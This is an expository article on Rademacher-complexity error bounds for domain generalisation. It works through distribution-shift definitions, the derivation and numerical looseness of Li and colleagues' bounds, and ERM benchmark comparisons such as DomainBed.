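# Rademacher-complexity bounds for domain generalisation, and the limits of the covariate-shift assumption

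## Domains, kinds of distribution shift and Rademacher complexity

Domain generalisation is the machine learning problem of training a model on data from several sources, called domains, and then using it on a source that was not in the training data. The scans from one hospital can form a domain, and so can one user's email. *Generalizing to Unseen Domains*, a survey by Wang, Lan and colleagues (2021), illustrates the task with the PACS image collection, where a model trains on sketches, cartoons and art paintings and then has to classify photographs. Ordinary learning theory assumes that training and test data come from the same probability distribution. Accuracy often drops when they do not, and nobody can collect data from every place where a model may be used.

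Good results on three domains do not guarantee good results on a fourth. Learning theorists have tried to provide a guarantee with a bound, which limits the expected error on unseen domains to at most the error on the training domains plus a penalty for the model's flexibility. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit random noise, is one way to compute the penalty. Some versions of the bound also assume covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs changes between domains but the rule that maps inputs to labels does not. Papers differ on whether the bound needs that assumption.

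### Sampling on two levels

A domain is a probability distribution p over pairs (x, y) of an input and its label. The standard model assumes an environment ℰ, which is a distribution over domains. The training data consist of m independent examples from each of n domains drawn independently from ℰ. The test domain is another independent draw from ℰ.

Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, credit this two-stage model to papers by Baxter from 1997 and 2000. Their motivating example is flow cytometry, a laboratory technique that records physical and chemical attributes of individual cells in, for instance, a blood sample. Before a pathologist can diagnose leukaemia, someone has to mark which cells are lymphocytes. Each patient is a domain, each cell is an example, and the training data come from patients whose cells an expert has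 already marked. Distributions vary from patient to patient for biological and technical reasons, but nearly every cell type tends to score high or low on most attributes in all patients, which makes a common environment plausible.

The test domain may be new, but it must come from the same environment ℰ as the training domains. For example, five hospitals that joined a study because they bought the same scanner are not independent draws from the world's hospitals, so a bound that assumes independent draws does not cover a sixth hospital with a different scanner.

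To measure success, fix a loss ℓ(f(x), y) between 0 and 1 that scores the prediction f(x) against the true label. The zero-one loss, for example, is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The risk Lₚ(f) is the expected loss of the model f on domain p. Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, take as their main goal a low average risk over the environment:

Lᴱ(f) = 𝔼ₚ[ Lₚ(f) ], with p drawn from ℰ.

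Nobody can compute this number, since it involves domains that nobody has seen. The empirical estimate replaces both expectations with averages over what is at hand:

L̂ᴱ(f) = (1/n) Σⱼ L̂ⱼ(f) = (1/mn) Σⱼ Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢⱼ), yᵢⱼ),

where j runs over the n training domains, i over the m examples in each, and L̂ⱼ(f) is the average loss on the examples from domain j. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the plainest learning method there is: pool all the data and choose the f with the lowest L̂ᴱ(f).

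A low average risk can hide poor performance on some domains. Suppose a model has risk 0.05 on nine tenths of the domains in an environment ℰ and risk 0.50 on the rest. Its average risk is only 0.095, but its worst-case risk, which is its risk on the hardest domain ℰ can produce, is 0.50. For a safety-critical system, the worst-case risk may matter more.

Domain adaptation is related to domain generalisation but easier, because the learner has data from the target domain during training, usually without labels. Wang and colleagues treat this access as the difference between the two fields. For example, developers building a spam filter for a new user are doing domain adaptation if they can use the user's unsorted inbox during training, and domain generalisation if the filter has to work from the user's first message.

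*Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization* (2023) places two families of methods between the two problems. Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model to unlabelled test samples. In marginal transfer learning, the predictor takes the distribution of unlabelled inputs as a second argument beside x. Blanchard and colleagues' method is marginal transfer learning, despite its paper's title, because it can use all of a new patient's unlabelled cells before labelling the first one. The predictor f(x) in the formulas above uses only the single input x.

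### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Li and colleagues put no limit on how two domains from the same environment may differ. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, on the other hand, state a later bound of the same family under the covariate-shift assumption. (They also write m for the number of domains and n for the examples in each, the reverse of Li and colleagues' letters, so their formulas need translating.) To see what is at stake one needs exact names for the differences, and these come from the two ways of splitting a joint distribution into factors:

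p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y).

In the first split, p(x) is the distribution of inputs and p(y|x) gives the probability of each label for a given input. In the second, p(y) gives the class proportions and p(x|y) is the distribution of inputs within each class.

*Covariate shift* means that p(x) changes between domains while p(y|x) stays the same. For example, a gardener and an accountant receive very different mail, but if they would agree on whether any given message is spam, then moving a spam filter from one inbox to the other is a case of covariate shift.

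*Label shift* means that the class proportions p(y) change while p(x|y) stays the same. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, imagine a pneumonia detector trained on chest X-rays from a population in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. In January the detector flags 5% of patients. A plausible explanation is an outbreak, in which pneumonia has become more common but still looks the same on an X-ray.

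*Concept shift* means that p(y|x) changes between domains, for any reason. For example, one customer looks forward to a shop's weekly newsletter and another reports it as spam. The right label for the same message depends on the customer, so a filter that uses only the message cannot satisfy both.

The definitions overlap, and the overlap is easy to miss. Label shift holds p(x|y) fixed, but by Bayes' rule

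p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y) / p(x),

so a change in p(y) normally moves p(y|x) as well. Lipton and colleagues make the point with a detector whose only input is whether the patient coughs, and some made-up rates show how large the effect can be. Say that 90% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a coughing patient has pneumonia with probability 0.0009 / (0.0009 + 0.0999), or about 0.9%. At a prevalence of 5% the same calculation gives 0.045 / (0.045 + 0.095), about 32%. The disease causes coughing exactly as often as before. Yet the correct inference from cough to disease has changed by a factor of more than thirty, and covariate shift is false.

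The exception is a problem in which each x can belong to only one class. Then p(y|x) is 0 or 1 whatever the class proportions are, so covariate shift and label shift can both hold. Recognising clearly printed digits comes close to this, but diagnosis from symptoms mostly does not. In all other problems, label shift is a special case of concept shift as defined above, though a simple one, because one number per class determines the whole change in p(y|x).

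Which assumption suits a task depends partly on the direction of causation. Lipton and colleagues cite an observation by Schölkopf and co-authors that covariate shift suits predicting effects from causes, while label shift suits predicting causes from effects. Diseases cause symptoms, so label shift suits a model that diagnoses disease from symptoms. Real domains may satisfy neither assumption. A second hospital may have both sicker patients and a different scanner, in which case p(y), p(x|y), p(x) and p(y|x) can all change at once.

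### Rademacher complexity

The other ingredient is older than the interest in domains and has nothing to do with them. Take a sample of N data points z₁, …, z_N and a class F of real-valued functions. Toss a fair coin for each point to get random signs σ₁, …, σ_N, each +1 or −1. Then search F for the function whose values agree best with the signs. The empirical Rademacher complexity is the average score of that search over all possible tosses:

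R̂(F) = 𝔼_σ [ sup over f in F of (1/N) Σᵢ σᵢ f(zᵢ) ],

where "sup" means the largest value, or the least upper bound if F attains no largest value. The signs contain nothing to learn, so a high score reflects only the flexibility of the class. Averaging R̂(F) over random samples as well gives the plain Rademacher complexity R(F).

A small case shows how it works. Let the inputs be two points on a line, x₁ to the left of x₂, and let F contain every classifier that picks a threshold and outputs −1 to the left of it and +1 to the right. On two points the class can produce the outputs (−1, −1), (−1, +1) and (+1, +1), but never (+1, −1). Four sign patterns are equally likely:

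| Random signs | Best match in the class | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| +1, +1 | +1, +1 | 1 |
| −1, −1 | −1, −1 | 1 |
| −1, +1 | −1, +1 | 1 |
| +1, −1 | +1, +1 or −1, −1 | 0 |

The average is 3/4. With a third point, the class can match four of the eight sign patterns perfectly. On each of the other four, its best function gets two signs right and one wrong, for a score of 1/3. The average falls to (4 + 4/3)/8 = 2/3. More data make it harder for a fixed class to fit random signs, and every useful bound of this kind depends on that decline.

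For classifiers with outputs ±1, the score equals one minus twice the error rate, so in principle one can find R̂(F) by training on coin-flip labels and seeing how low the training error goes. A single fixed function scores 0 on average, and a class that can produce every pattern of signs scores 1. The textbook chapter *Rademacher Complexity and VC-Dimension* notes that for some classes the search over f is computationally hard. In practice people use upper bounds, two of which are very common.

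The first is for linear functions x ↦ ⟨w, x⟩, the weighted sums of the input's coordinates, with a weight vector w of length at most B and inputs of length at most X. For these

R̂(F) ≤ BX/√N.

The University of British Columbia's lecture notes on learning theory prove the bound in a few lines. For given signs, the best w points in the same direction as the vector Σᵢ σᵢxᵢ, so the score is B/N times the length of that vector. The vector is the end point of a random walk with N steps of length at most X. Because the signs are independent, the cross terms cancel on average and the expected squared length is at most NX², so the expected length is at most X√N. Multiplying by B/N gives the bound BX/√N. It doesn't depend on the number of coordinates, so a model with a million weights can have low complexity if the weights are small. With B = 2 and X = 1, the bound is 0.02 for 10,000 points and 0.89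 for five.

The second covers a finite class. If F contains |F| functions and the losses lie in [0,1], then

R̂(F) ≤ √(2 ln|F| / N).

This is a case of Massart's lemma. Each function's score against random signs is a random number of size at most about 1/√N, and the largest of many such numbers grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their count. With 10,000 points, a thousand models give a bound of 0.037 and a million give 0.053. The constant is loose, since subtracting 1/2 from every loss halves the bound without changing the complexity, but the simpler form is the usual one. The lemma also helps with infinite classes, because only the distinct output patterns on the sample matter. For example, the infinitely many threshold classifiers above produce only N + 1 patterns on N points.

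The linear result concerns the complexity of the model's outputs, but an error bound requires the complexity of its losses. By Talagrand's contraction lemma, the class of losses is no more complex than the class of outputs if the loss never changes by more than the prediction does (that is, if it is 1-Lipschitz). For the zero-one loss and outputs of ±1, the complexity of the losses is exactly half that of the outputs, so the value in the threshold example falls from 3/4 to 3/8.

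### The bound for one distribution, and McDiarmid's inequality

Suppose now that there is a single distribution, with N independent examples from it. Write L(f) for the risk, L̂(f) for the average loss on the sample and R̂(F) for the complexity of the losses of the models in F. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the sample, every f in F satisfies

L(f) ≤ L̂(f) + 2R̂(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ) / (2N)).

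The result goes back to Bartlett and Mendelson's *Rademacher and Gaussian Complexities* (2002), but the constants here follow the textbook chapter. Bartlett and Mendelson define the complexity with 2/N instead of 1/N and take the absolute value of the sum, so their R already includes the factor 2 that appears in front of R here.

L̂(f) is the training error. The complexity term 2R̂(F) accounts for the freedom to choose f after looking at the data. The inequality must hold for every f in F so that it covers whichever model the training procedure returns. The last term, the confidence term, accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample and does not depend on the models. Take the linear class above with B = 2 and X = 1, a 1-Lipschitz loss in [0,1], a training loss of 0.10 and δ = 0.05. With 10,000 examples the bound is 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.04, or about 0.18. With 100 examples it is 0.10 + 0.40 + 0.41,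 or 0.91, which is barely informative because the loss cannot exceed 1. A bound above 1 is vacuous. The bound is always vacuous for a class of classifiers that can memorise any labelling of the sample, since under the zero-one loss its complexity is 1/2 and the middle term alone is 1.

Older bounds used the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class can label in every possible way, which does not depend on how the data are distributed. Rademacher complexity does depend on the sample, and Bartlett and Mendelson show that Rademacher bounds are never much worse than VC bounds and can be considerably better.

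The confidence term comes from McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to quantities that depend on many independent random inputs. If changing any one input can move such a quantity only a little, the quantity is almost always close to its average. This is true of an ordinary mean, and also of the largest gap L(f) − L̂(f) over a whole class of models. Replacing one of N examples changes every L̂(f) by at most 1/N, so it changes the largest gap by at most 1/N. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the largest gap exceeds its average by at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2N)).

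The remaining step is to bound the average gap, using a second sample of the same size, called a "ghost sample", as a stand-in for the true risk. The average gap is at most the average of the largest difference, over f, between the loss on the ghost sample and the loss on the real one. Both samples come from the same distribution, so swapping the i-th real example with the i-th ghost example on a coin toss does not change that average. The random signs σᵢ represent these coin tosses. Separating the two samples then leaves two copies of the Rademacher complexity, hence the factor 2. A second use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces R(F) with the sample's own R̂(F). This adds two more copies of the square root to the first, which gives the factor 3. Splitting δ between the two uses of the inequality turns ln(1/δ) into ln(2/δ).

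These results require independent examples, but the mn examples from two-level sampling are not all independent, because cells from the same patient share that patient's peculiarities. Setting N = mn in the formula above would treat ten thousand cells from each of five patients as fifty thousand independent pieces of evidence about patients in general. A bound for unseen domains must therefore include the sampling error of the domains as well as that of the examples.

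## How the bound on unseen-domain risk is derived

*Generalizing from Several Related Classification Tasks to a New Unlabeled Sample* (2011), by Blanchard, Lee and Scott, introduced the problem of domain generalisation and gave its first error bound. The paper used a kernel method to identify the lymphocytes in a new patient's blood sample. A kernel is a function that scores how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method predicts from a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to the training inputs. In marginal transfer learning, an input is a cell x together with the distribution of its patient's cells, so two inputs count as similar only if both the cells and the patients' distributions are alike.

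Each such weighted sum has a norm, which does the job that the length of the weight vector does for linear functions. The bound covers all functions with norm at most B. Write L∞(f) for the average risk over the environment when the predictor receives each new domain's exact input distribution. With n domains and m examples in each, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every f in the class:

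|L̂ᴱ(f) − L∞(f)| ≤ C [ B((ln n + ln(1/δ))/m)^(α/2) + B/√n + √(ln(1/δ)/n) ].

The constant C depends on the kernels and the loss. The exponent α is at most 1 and depends on how smoothly the kernel varies from one distribution to another. For a Gaussian-like kernel, α is 1.

The term containing m arises because the predictor takes a patient's distribution of cells as input, and that distribution has to be estimated from only m cells. The estimate must be good for all n patients at once, which is why ln n appears. The bound for a predictor f(x) that looks at one cell at a time does not have this term. The other two terms shrink only as the number of patients grows. In the proof, Blanchard and colleagues split the rest of the error into a part due to sampling examples and a part due to sampling domains, and bound each part using McDiarmid's inequality and random signs.

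This bound covers only kernel methods, so it excludes neural networks. Li and colleagues point to other restrictions in earlier work. Some bounds assume that every domain is a mixture of a few fixed prototypes, and one by Ahuja and colleagues covers only finite hypothesis classes, which excludes even linear models. Li and colleagues wanted a bound for any hypothesis class whose Rademacher complexity can be calculated.

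### The theorem and its two gaps

Theorem 1 in the 2022 version of their paper (they rewrote it in 2024) states that, for a loss between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − 2δ every f in F satisfies

Lᴱ(f) ≤ L̂ᴱ(f) + 2R̂ₘₙ(F) + 2R̂ₙ(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here R̂ₘₙ(F) is the empirical Rademacher complexity of the losses on all mn training examples, and R̂ₙ(F) is the same quantity on n examples, one from each domain. The theorem also assumes a 1-Lipschitz loss, but the proof never uses this assumption, because both complexities are already complexities of losses. The assumption is useful afterwards, for replacing these complexities with that of the model's outputs.

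To derive the bound, put the average true risk on the n training domains between the two quantities of interest:

L̄(f) = (1/n) Σⱼ Lⱼ(f), where Lⱼ(f) is the risk on training domain pⱼ.

Then

Lᴱ(f) − L̂ᴱ(f) = [Lᴱ(f) − L̄(f)] + [L̄(f) − L̂ᴱ(f)].

With unlimited examples from each training hospital, L̄(f) − L̂ᴱ(f) would vanish. Only more hospitals can shrink Lᴱ(f) − L̄(f).

**Examples within domains.** This step treats the n training domains, here patients, as fixed. Cells from the same patient were dependent because they share that patient's peculiarities. With the patients fixed, those peculiarities are no longer random, so all mn cells are independent draws. They still come from n different distributions, but McDiarmid's inequality requires only independence, so the argument for a single distribution applies almost unchanged.

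Let Φ be the largest value of L̄(f) − L̂ᴱ(f) over all f in F. Replacing one example moves L̂ᴱ(f) by at most 1/(mn), so with probability at least 1 − δ/2

Φ ≤ 𝔼[Φ] + √(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)).

To bound 𝔼[Φ], draw a ghost sample. Each ghost example has to come from the same domain as the real example it is paired with, since otherwise swapping the two would change the distribution of the data. With that precaution the swapping argument works as before, with a random sign σᵢⱼ for each example, and gives 𝔼[Φ] ≤ 2𝔼[R̂ₘₙ(F)]. Another use of McDiarmid's inequality replaces the expected complexity with the one measured on the sample, at a cost of two more square roots and another δ/2 of probability. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every f in F satisfies

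L̄(f) ≤ L̂ᴱ(f) + 2R̂ₘₙ(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)).

This inequality is useful on its own. It bounds the average risk on new examples from the hospitals that took part in training.

**Domains within the environment.** Now each domain becomes a data point. The domains are independent draws from ℰ, and Lⱼ(f) takes the place that the loss on one example had a moment ago. Let Ψ be the largest value of Lᴱ(f) − L̄(f) over F. Replacing one domain moves L̄(f) by at most 1/n, so with probability at least 1 − δ/2

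Ψ ≤ 𝔼[Ψ] + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The same swapping argument, with n ghost domains drawn from ℰ, now needs only one sign for each domain:

𝔼[Ψ] ≤ 2𝔼[ sup over f in F of (1/n) Σⱼ σⱼLⱼ(f) ].

None of this restricts how two domains may differ, so the theorem does not require covariate shift. But its right-hand side contains the true risks Lⱼ(f), which nobody can compute.

### One example in place of a domain

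Li and colleagues get rid of the true risks by replacing each one with the loss on a single example (xⱼ, yⱼ) from that domain:

𝔼[ sup over f of (1/n) Σⱼ σⱼLⱼ(f) ] ≤ 𝔼[ sup over f of (1/n) Σⱼ σⱼℓ(f(xⱼ), yⱼ) ].

The inequality holds because Lⱼ(f) is the average of ℓ(f(xⱼ), yⱼ) over the draw of the example, and the largest of several averages never exceeds the average of the largest values. The right-hand side is 𝔼[R̂ₙ(F)], an ordinary Rademacher complexity on n examples, for which textbooks give formulas. The proof then uses McDiarmid's inequality one last time to replace this expectation with the measured R̂ₙ(F), which adds 2√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)). Combining the two levels gives Theorem 1. The proof uses McDiarmid's inequality four times, each with a failure probability of at most δ/2, so the theorem holds with probability 1 − 2δ.

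The step drops the averaging within each domain. On the left, a model's average losses over whole hospitals have to match the random signs, and those averages may differ little between models in F. On the right, only its losses on one scan from each hospital have to match, and a flexible class can contain a model whose losses do so by chance.

For example, suppose F contains 1,000 classifiers, each with a risk between 0.10 and 0.20 on every domain, and let n = 100. The domain risks all lie within 0.05 of 0.15, so Massart's lemma limits their complexity to 0.05 × √((2 ln 1000)/100), or about 0.019. Zero-one losses on single examples lie 0.5 from their midpoint, so the same lemma limits their complexity to about 0.19. The bound doubles the complexity, so the step raises the limit on this part of the penalty from about 0.04 to 0.37.

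With very few domains, the bound can be vacuous for almost any class. Straight lines in the plane can divide three points in all eight ways, unless the points lie on a line, so with n = 3 even this class can have R̂ₙ(F) = 1/2 under the zero-one loss. Then 2R̂ₙ(F) = 1, and the bound is vacuous before any other terms are added. A million scans from each of the three hospitals would not help, because R̂ₙ(F) is computed from only one scan per hospital.

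The step loses nothing in environments where all the examples in a domain are identical, because the loss on one example is then the domain's risk. Theorem 1 makes no assumption about how varied a domain is, so it must cover this case. A sharper result would need a condition that rules it out.

### A shorter proof with fewer terms

The journal version of *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, which Blanchard and colleagues published in 2021, already contains a bound for general classes. It treats the whole labelled data set from one domain as a single data point, whose loss is L̂ⱼ(f). The n data sets are independent draws, and the expected value of L̂ⱼ(f) is exactly Lᴱ(f), so the standard argument for one distribution applies directly. For predictors f(x) and losses in [0,1], its one-sided form is

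Lᴱ(f) ≤ L̂ᴱ(f) + 2Rₙ(F) + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)),

with probability at least 1 − δ. Rₙ(F) is the expected value of R̂ₙ(F). (The published theorem bounds the gap in both directions and takes absolute values inside the complexity.)

Li and colleagues count the journal article among the earlier results that cover only particular model classes or rest on strong assumptions. That description fits its kernel theorems but not this theorem, which holds for any class with bounded losses.

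The short proof also shows that two of the four penalty terms in Theorem 1 are unnecessary. If one prefers the measured complexity to the expected one, a second use of McDiarmid's inequality gives

Lᴱ(f) ≤ L̂ᴱ(f) + 2R̂ₙ(F) + 3√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)),

again with probability at least 1 − δ. This is Theorem 1 without its mn terms and with a smaller chance of failure. The separate treatment of examples was not needed for this purpose, because the noise in a finite data set is already part of the variation between data sets.

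Blanchard and colleagues also use the one-example step. Just before it, their proof contains the complexity of the averages L̂ⱼ(f), which is never larger than the one-example version. One can in principle compute it from the training data. Stopping there would give a tighter bound for many classes, but not for a class that can memorise all mn examples, since its functions can set the values of L̂ⱼ(f) to 0 or 1 in any combination across domains.

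The same view of the data explains a result about their kernel method. Suppose the kernel is rich enough and the penalty on the norm shrinks at a suitable rate. Then the method's risk on new data sets of the same kind as the training sets approaches the lowest possible value as the number of domains, n, grows, even if the number of examples in each domain, m, stays bounded. To reach the lowest possible L∞(f), where the predictor is given the new domain's exact input distribution, m has to grow as well. The 2011 theorem required n to grow no faster than some power of m, and the journal version removed that condition along with the ln n.

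### The bound in numbers

With δ = 0.05, Theorem 1 holds with probability at least 0.90, and its last term is

3√(ln 40/(2n)) ≈ 4.07/√n.

For three training domains, as in the PACS task, the last term is about 2.35. The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound is vacuous for every class of models and every m. The term first drops below 1 at n = 17, so the bound is vacuous for any smaller number of domains. Reducing the term to 0.1 takes about 1,660 domains, or about 1,970 if the whole statement is to hold with probability 0.95 instead of 0.90.

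The complexity terms are added to that. The table uses the linear class and 1-Lipschitz loss from the single-distribution example, with m = 1,000 examples per domain. For this class, R̂ₙ(F) is at most 2/√n. The complexity of losses in [0,1] never exceeds 1/2, so 2R̂ₙ(F) is at most 1.

| Training domains n | Both mn terms together | Limit on 2R̂ₙ(F) | Last term | Total penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
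| 3 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 2.35 | 3.50 |
| 17 | 0.06 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2.02 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.83 |
| 1,660 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

Collecting a thousand times more examples from each domain would shrink only the mn column, which contributes little to the bound anyway. The number of domains, here hospitals or patients, matters much more.

Part of the problem is that the constants are larger than necessary. The last term has a factor of 3 because the complexity is measured on the sample, but for linear functions the limit 2/√n holds on every sample, so no measurement is needed. The short proof then gives a last term of √(ln 20/(2n)), which falls to 0.1 at 150 domains instead of 1,660, and the bound holds with higher confidence. The total penalty for the linear class falls to 0.2 at about 680 domains, compared with about 1,730 under Theorem 1. Better constants do not change the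 rate, however, and the bound is still too loose to be useful with three domains, where the last term alone is 0.71.

A model can perform well even when its bound is vacuous. In 2011, Blanchard and colleagues tested their method on blood samples from 35 healthy people, training on 1,000 cells from each of ten people and testing on the other 25. A single classifier of the form f(x), trained on the pooled cells, mislabelled 2.32% of the test cells. Their method, which also uses the distribution, reduced this only slightly, to 2.29%. With n = 10, the last term of Theorem 1 is 1.29, which alone makes the bound vacuous. The theorem has to hold even in environments where patients differ greatly, and these people's samples were evidently much more alike than that.

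### How far ERM is from the best model in its class

Theorem 1 bounds the risk itself. Corollary 1 of the same paper bounds the excess risk of ERM. Let f̂ be the model that ERM returns, and let f* be the model in F with the lowest average risk over the environment. The excess risk splits into three differences:

Lᴱ(f̂) − Lᴱ(f*) = [Lᴱ(f̂) − L̂ᴱ(f̂)] + [L̂ᴱ(f̂) − L̂ᴱ(f*)] + [L̂ᴱ(f*) − Lᴱ(f*)].

The difference in training loss, L̂ᴱ(f̂) − L̂ᴱ(f*), is never positive, because f̂ has the lowest training loss in F by construction. The difference L̂ᴱ(f*) − Lᴱ(f*) averages out to zero over random training sets, since f* does not depend on which training set one happens to draw. That leaves the gap between the risk of f̂ and its training loss, and the derivation above has already bounded the average of that gap at both levels. With probability at least 1 − 2δ,

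𝔼[Lᴱ(f̂) − Lᴱ(f*)] ≤ 2R̂ₘₙ(F) + 2R̂ₙ(F) + 2√(ln(2/δ)/(2mn)) + 2√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)).

The bound is on an expected value, but it holds only with a given probability because the complexities on the right-hand side are computed from one particular sample, which may be unrepresentative. The left-hand side is already an average over training sets and does not have to be corrected for an unrepresentative one, so the factor in front of the square roots is 2 instead of 3.

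For typical classes the right-hand side shrinks like 1/√(mn) + 1/√n, and Li and colleagues treat this as the rate that any method claimed to beat ERM must improve on. The risk can still be large when the excess risk is small. For example, if the best model in F is wrong on 40% of cases in the average domain, ERM with unlimited domains will also be wrong on about 40%.

### From the average to a single new domain

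A hospital that is about to install a model cares about its own patients, and a low average over all hospitals is only indirectly reassuring. Li and colleagues pass from the average to a single domain with Cantelli's inequality, a one-sided relative of Chebyshev's. For any random quantity with variance v, the probability that it exceeds its mean by t or more is at most v/(v + t²). Setting this equal to a chosen failure probability κ and solving for t gives t = √(v(1 − κ)/κ). Apply it to the risk of a fixed model on a random domain p from ℰ. With probability at least 1 − κ,

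Lₚ(f) ≤ Lᴱ(f) + √( ((1 − κ)/κ) Var[L_q(f)] ),

where the variance is over domains q from the same environment. A trained model counts as fixed here, because the new domain is independent of the training data.

The earlier model, with risk 0.05 on nine tenths of the domains and 0.50 on the rest, has an average risk of 0.095 and a variance of 0.018. For κ = 0.05 the inequality gives 0.095 + 0.59, or about 0.68, which is above the true worst case of 0.50 but still informative. If a model has the same risk on every domain, the variance is zero and a bound on the average risk also bounds the risk on each domain.

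In practice nobody knows the variance, and Li and colleagues warn that a model with a low variance on the training domains need not have a low one over the environment. They use an upper limit instead. Since the risk lies between 0 and 1, its square is no larger than the risk itself, so

Var[L_q(f)] ≤ 𝔼[L_q(f)²] ≤ 𝔼[L_q(f)] = Lᴱ(f).

The paper's proof wrongly equates the variance of one domain's risk with the variance of an average over n domains, which is n times smaller. The derivation above does not use that equation, so the conclusion still holds.

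Now let A be any upper bound on Lᴱ(f) that holds with probability 1 − 2δ, such as the one from Theorem 1. Substituting A for both the average and the variance gives Theorem 2, by which, with probability at least 1 − (2δ + κ),

Lₚ(f) ≤ A + √( ((1 − κ)/κ) A ).

A belongs under the root because it replaces a variance. Li and colleagues' formula has it there, but some electronic copies of the paper show it outside, apparently because of a conversion error. That version is false. Suppose a model has risk 0.6 on 6% of domains and 0 on the others. Its average risk is 0.036, so A = 0.04 is a valid bound. With κ = 0.05 and A outside the root, the formula would give a risk below 0.22 on at least 95% of domains, but the risk is 0.6 on 6% of them. With A under the root, the formula gives 0.91, which is a valid bound but too loose to be very useful.

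For κ = 0.05, the bound in Theorem 2 is below 1 only if A is below about 0.048. Getting A that low from Theorem 1 takes about 7,300 training domains, even if the training loss and the complexity of the class are both zero.

Markov's inequality is simpler and gives a tighter bound. It states that a nonnegative quantity with mean at most A exceeds A/κ with probability at most κ. For A = 0.04 and κ = 0.05, this gives 0.80, where Theorem 2 gives 0.91. More generally, let u = A(1 − κ)/κ. Markov's bound is A + u and Theorem 2's is A + √u, so Markov's is smaller whenever u is between 0 and 1, and Theorem 2 is vacuous whenever u is 1 or more. Cantelli's inequality is worth using when one knows something about the variance, but substituting A for the variance discards that information.

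Both inequalities allow a fraction κ of domains to be arbitrarily bad, so neither is strictly a worst-case bound. As κ goes to zero, both bounds grow without limit. With κ = 0.2, the exceptions could include the entire hard tenth of the environment in the earlier example.

### Whether one complexity setting serves both goals

Li and colleagues infer from Theorem 2 that one tuning procedure, based on held-out domains, can limit both the average risk and the risk on a single domain, a result they call somewhat surprising. Developers usually control a model's complexity through regularisation, an adjustable penalty on large weights. The expression A + √(((1 − κ)/κ)A) rises whenever A rises, so the regularisation strength that minimises the bound on the average risk also minimises the bound on a single domain's risk.

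This is correct for the bounds. It does not follow for the risks themselves. Suppose that weak regularisation produces the uneven model from the Cantelli example, and that strong regularisation produces a model with risk 0.12 everywhere:

| Regularisation | Average risk | Worst-case risk | Cantelli with the true variance, κ = 0.05 | Theorem 2 with A equal to the true average, κ = 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
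| Weak | 0.095 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 1.44 |
| Strong | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 1.63 |

Weak regularisation gives a lower average error but a much higher worst-case error. Cantelli's inequality with the true variances gives a smaller bound for the strong setting, which is the right ranking if the hardest domains matter. Theorem 2 gives a smaller bound for the weak one, because it replaces the variance with the average and so doesn't distinguish a model whose error is similar across domains from one whose error varies widely. The two bounds agree because of that substitution, so their agreement is no evidence that the two goals agree in practice. A developer who tunes on held-out domains has a separate error rate for each and can look at the highest as well as the mean, though with only three or four domains the highest is a poor guide to the hardest domain in the environment.

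## What the bound predicts about model complexity, and the tests

A bound that is far too large to estimate the error rate can still help a developer choose a model, provided it is lowest for the model with the lowest true risk. Li and colleagues draw two predictions of this kind from Theorem 1. The first is that the best model for unseen domains should be less complex than the best model for new examples from the training domains. The second is that developers should set the strength of regularisation by testing on held-out domains.

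For linear functions, the prediction about complexity takes only a few lines. Let T(B) be the lowest training loss that a weight vector of length at most B can reach. The bound for new examples from the training domains adds a complexity penalty of 2BX/√(mn). The bound for unseen domains adds a further 2BX/√n, so each unit of B costs 1 + √m times as much, or about 33 times as much with 1,000 examples per domain. Apart from constants, both bounds have the form T(B) + cB, with a larger c for unseen domains. Suppose B₁ minimises the bound for c₁ and B₂ minimises it for a larger c₂. Then

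T(B₁) + c₁B₁ ≤ T(B₂) + c₁B₂ and T(B₂) + c₂B₂ ≤ T(B₁) + c₂B₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (c₂ − c₁)(B₂ − B₁) ≤ 0, so B₂ is no larger than B₁. This is a fact about the bounds, and only experiments can show whether the true risks behave the same way.

The prediction about tuning concerns two kinds of validation. Suppose a developer trains on the sketches, cartoons and paintings in PACS and keeps the photographs for the final test. Instance-wise validation sets aside some images from each of the three training domains and picks the regularisation strength that does best on them. Domain-wise validation trains on two of the domains, measures accuracy on the third, repeats this with each domain held out in turn, and picks the strength with the best average. Instance-wise validation estimates the risk on the training domains, which is usually lower than the risk on new ones. Domain-wise validation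 gives an unbiased estimate of the average risk over the environment, though for a model trained on one domain fewer. This argument assumes only that domains are independent draws from ℰ and doesn't use Rademacher complexity, so a success for domain-wise validation supports the sampling model more than it supports the bound.

### DomainBed

Both predictions were a response to an awkward result in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2021). By 2020 researchers had published dozens of specialised methods for domain generalisation, but had tested them with different networks and tuning procedures. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared fourteen methods under the same conditions on seven image-classification benchmarks, and their code, released as DomainBed, became the standard test suite. For each method and each choice of test domain, they tried 20 random settings of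 the hyperparameters (such as the learning rate). They repeated the whole study three times, training 58,000 models in total.

Plain ERM did about as well as anything else. The strongest competitor was CORAL, which adds a penalty that pushes the mean and covariance of a network's internal features to match across domains. The average accuracies over the seven benchmarks, in per cent, were:

| How the hyperparameters were chosen | ERM | CORAL |
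| --- | --- | --- |
| Instance-wise validation | 66.6 | 67.5 |
| Domain-wise validation | 63.2 | 65.0 |
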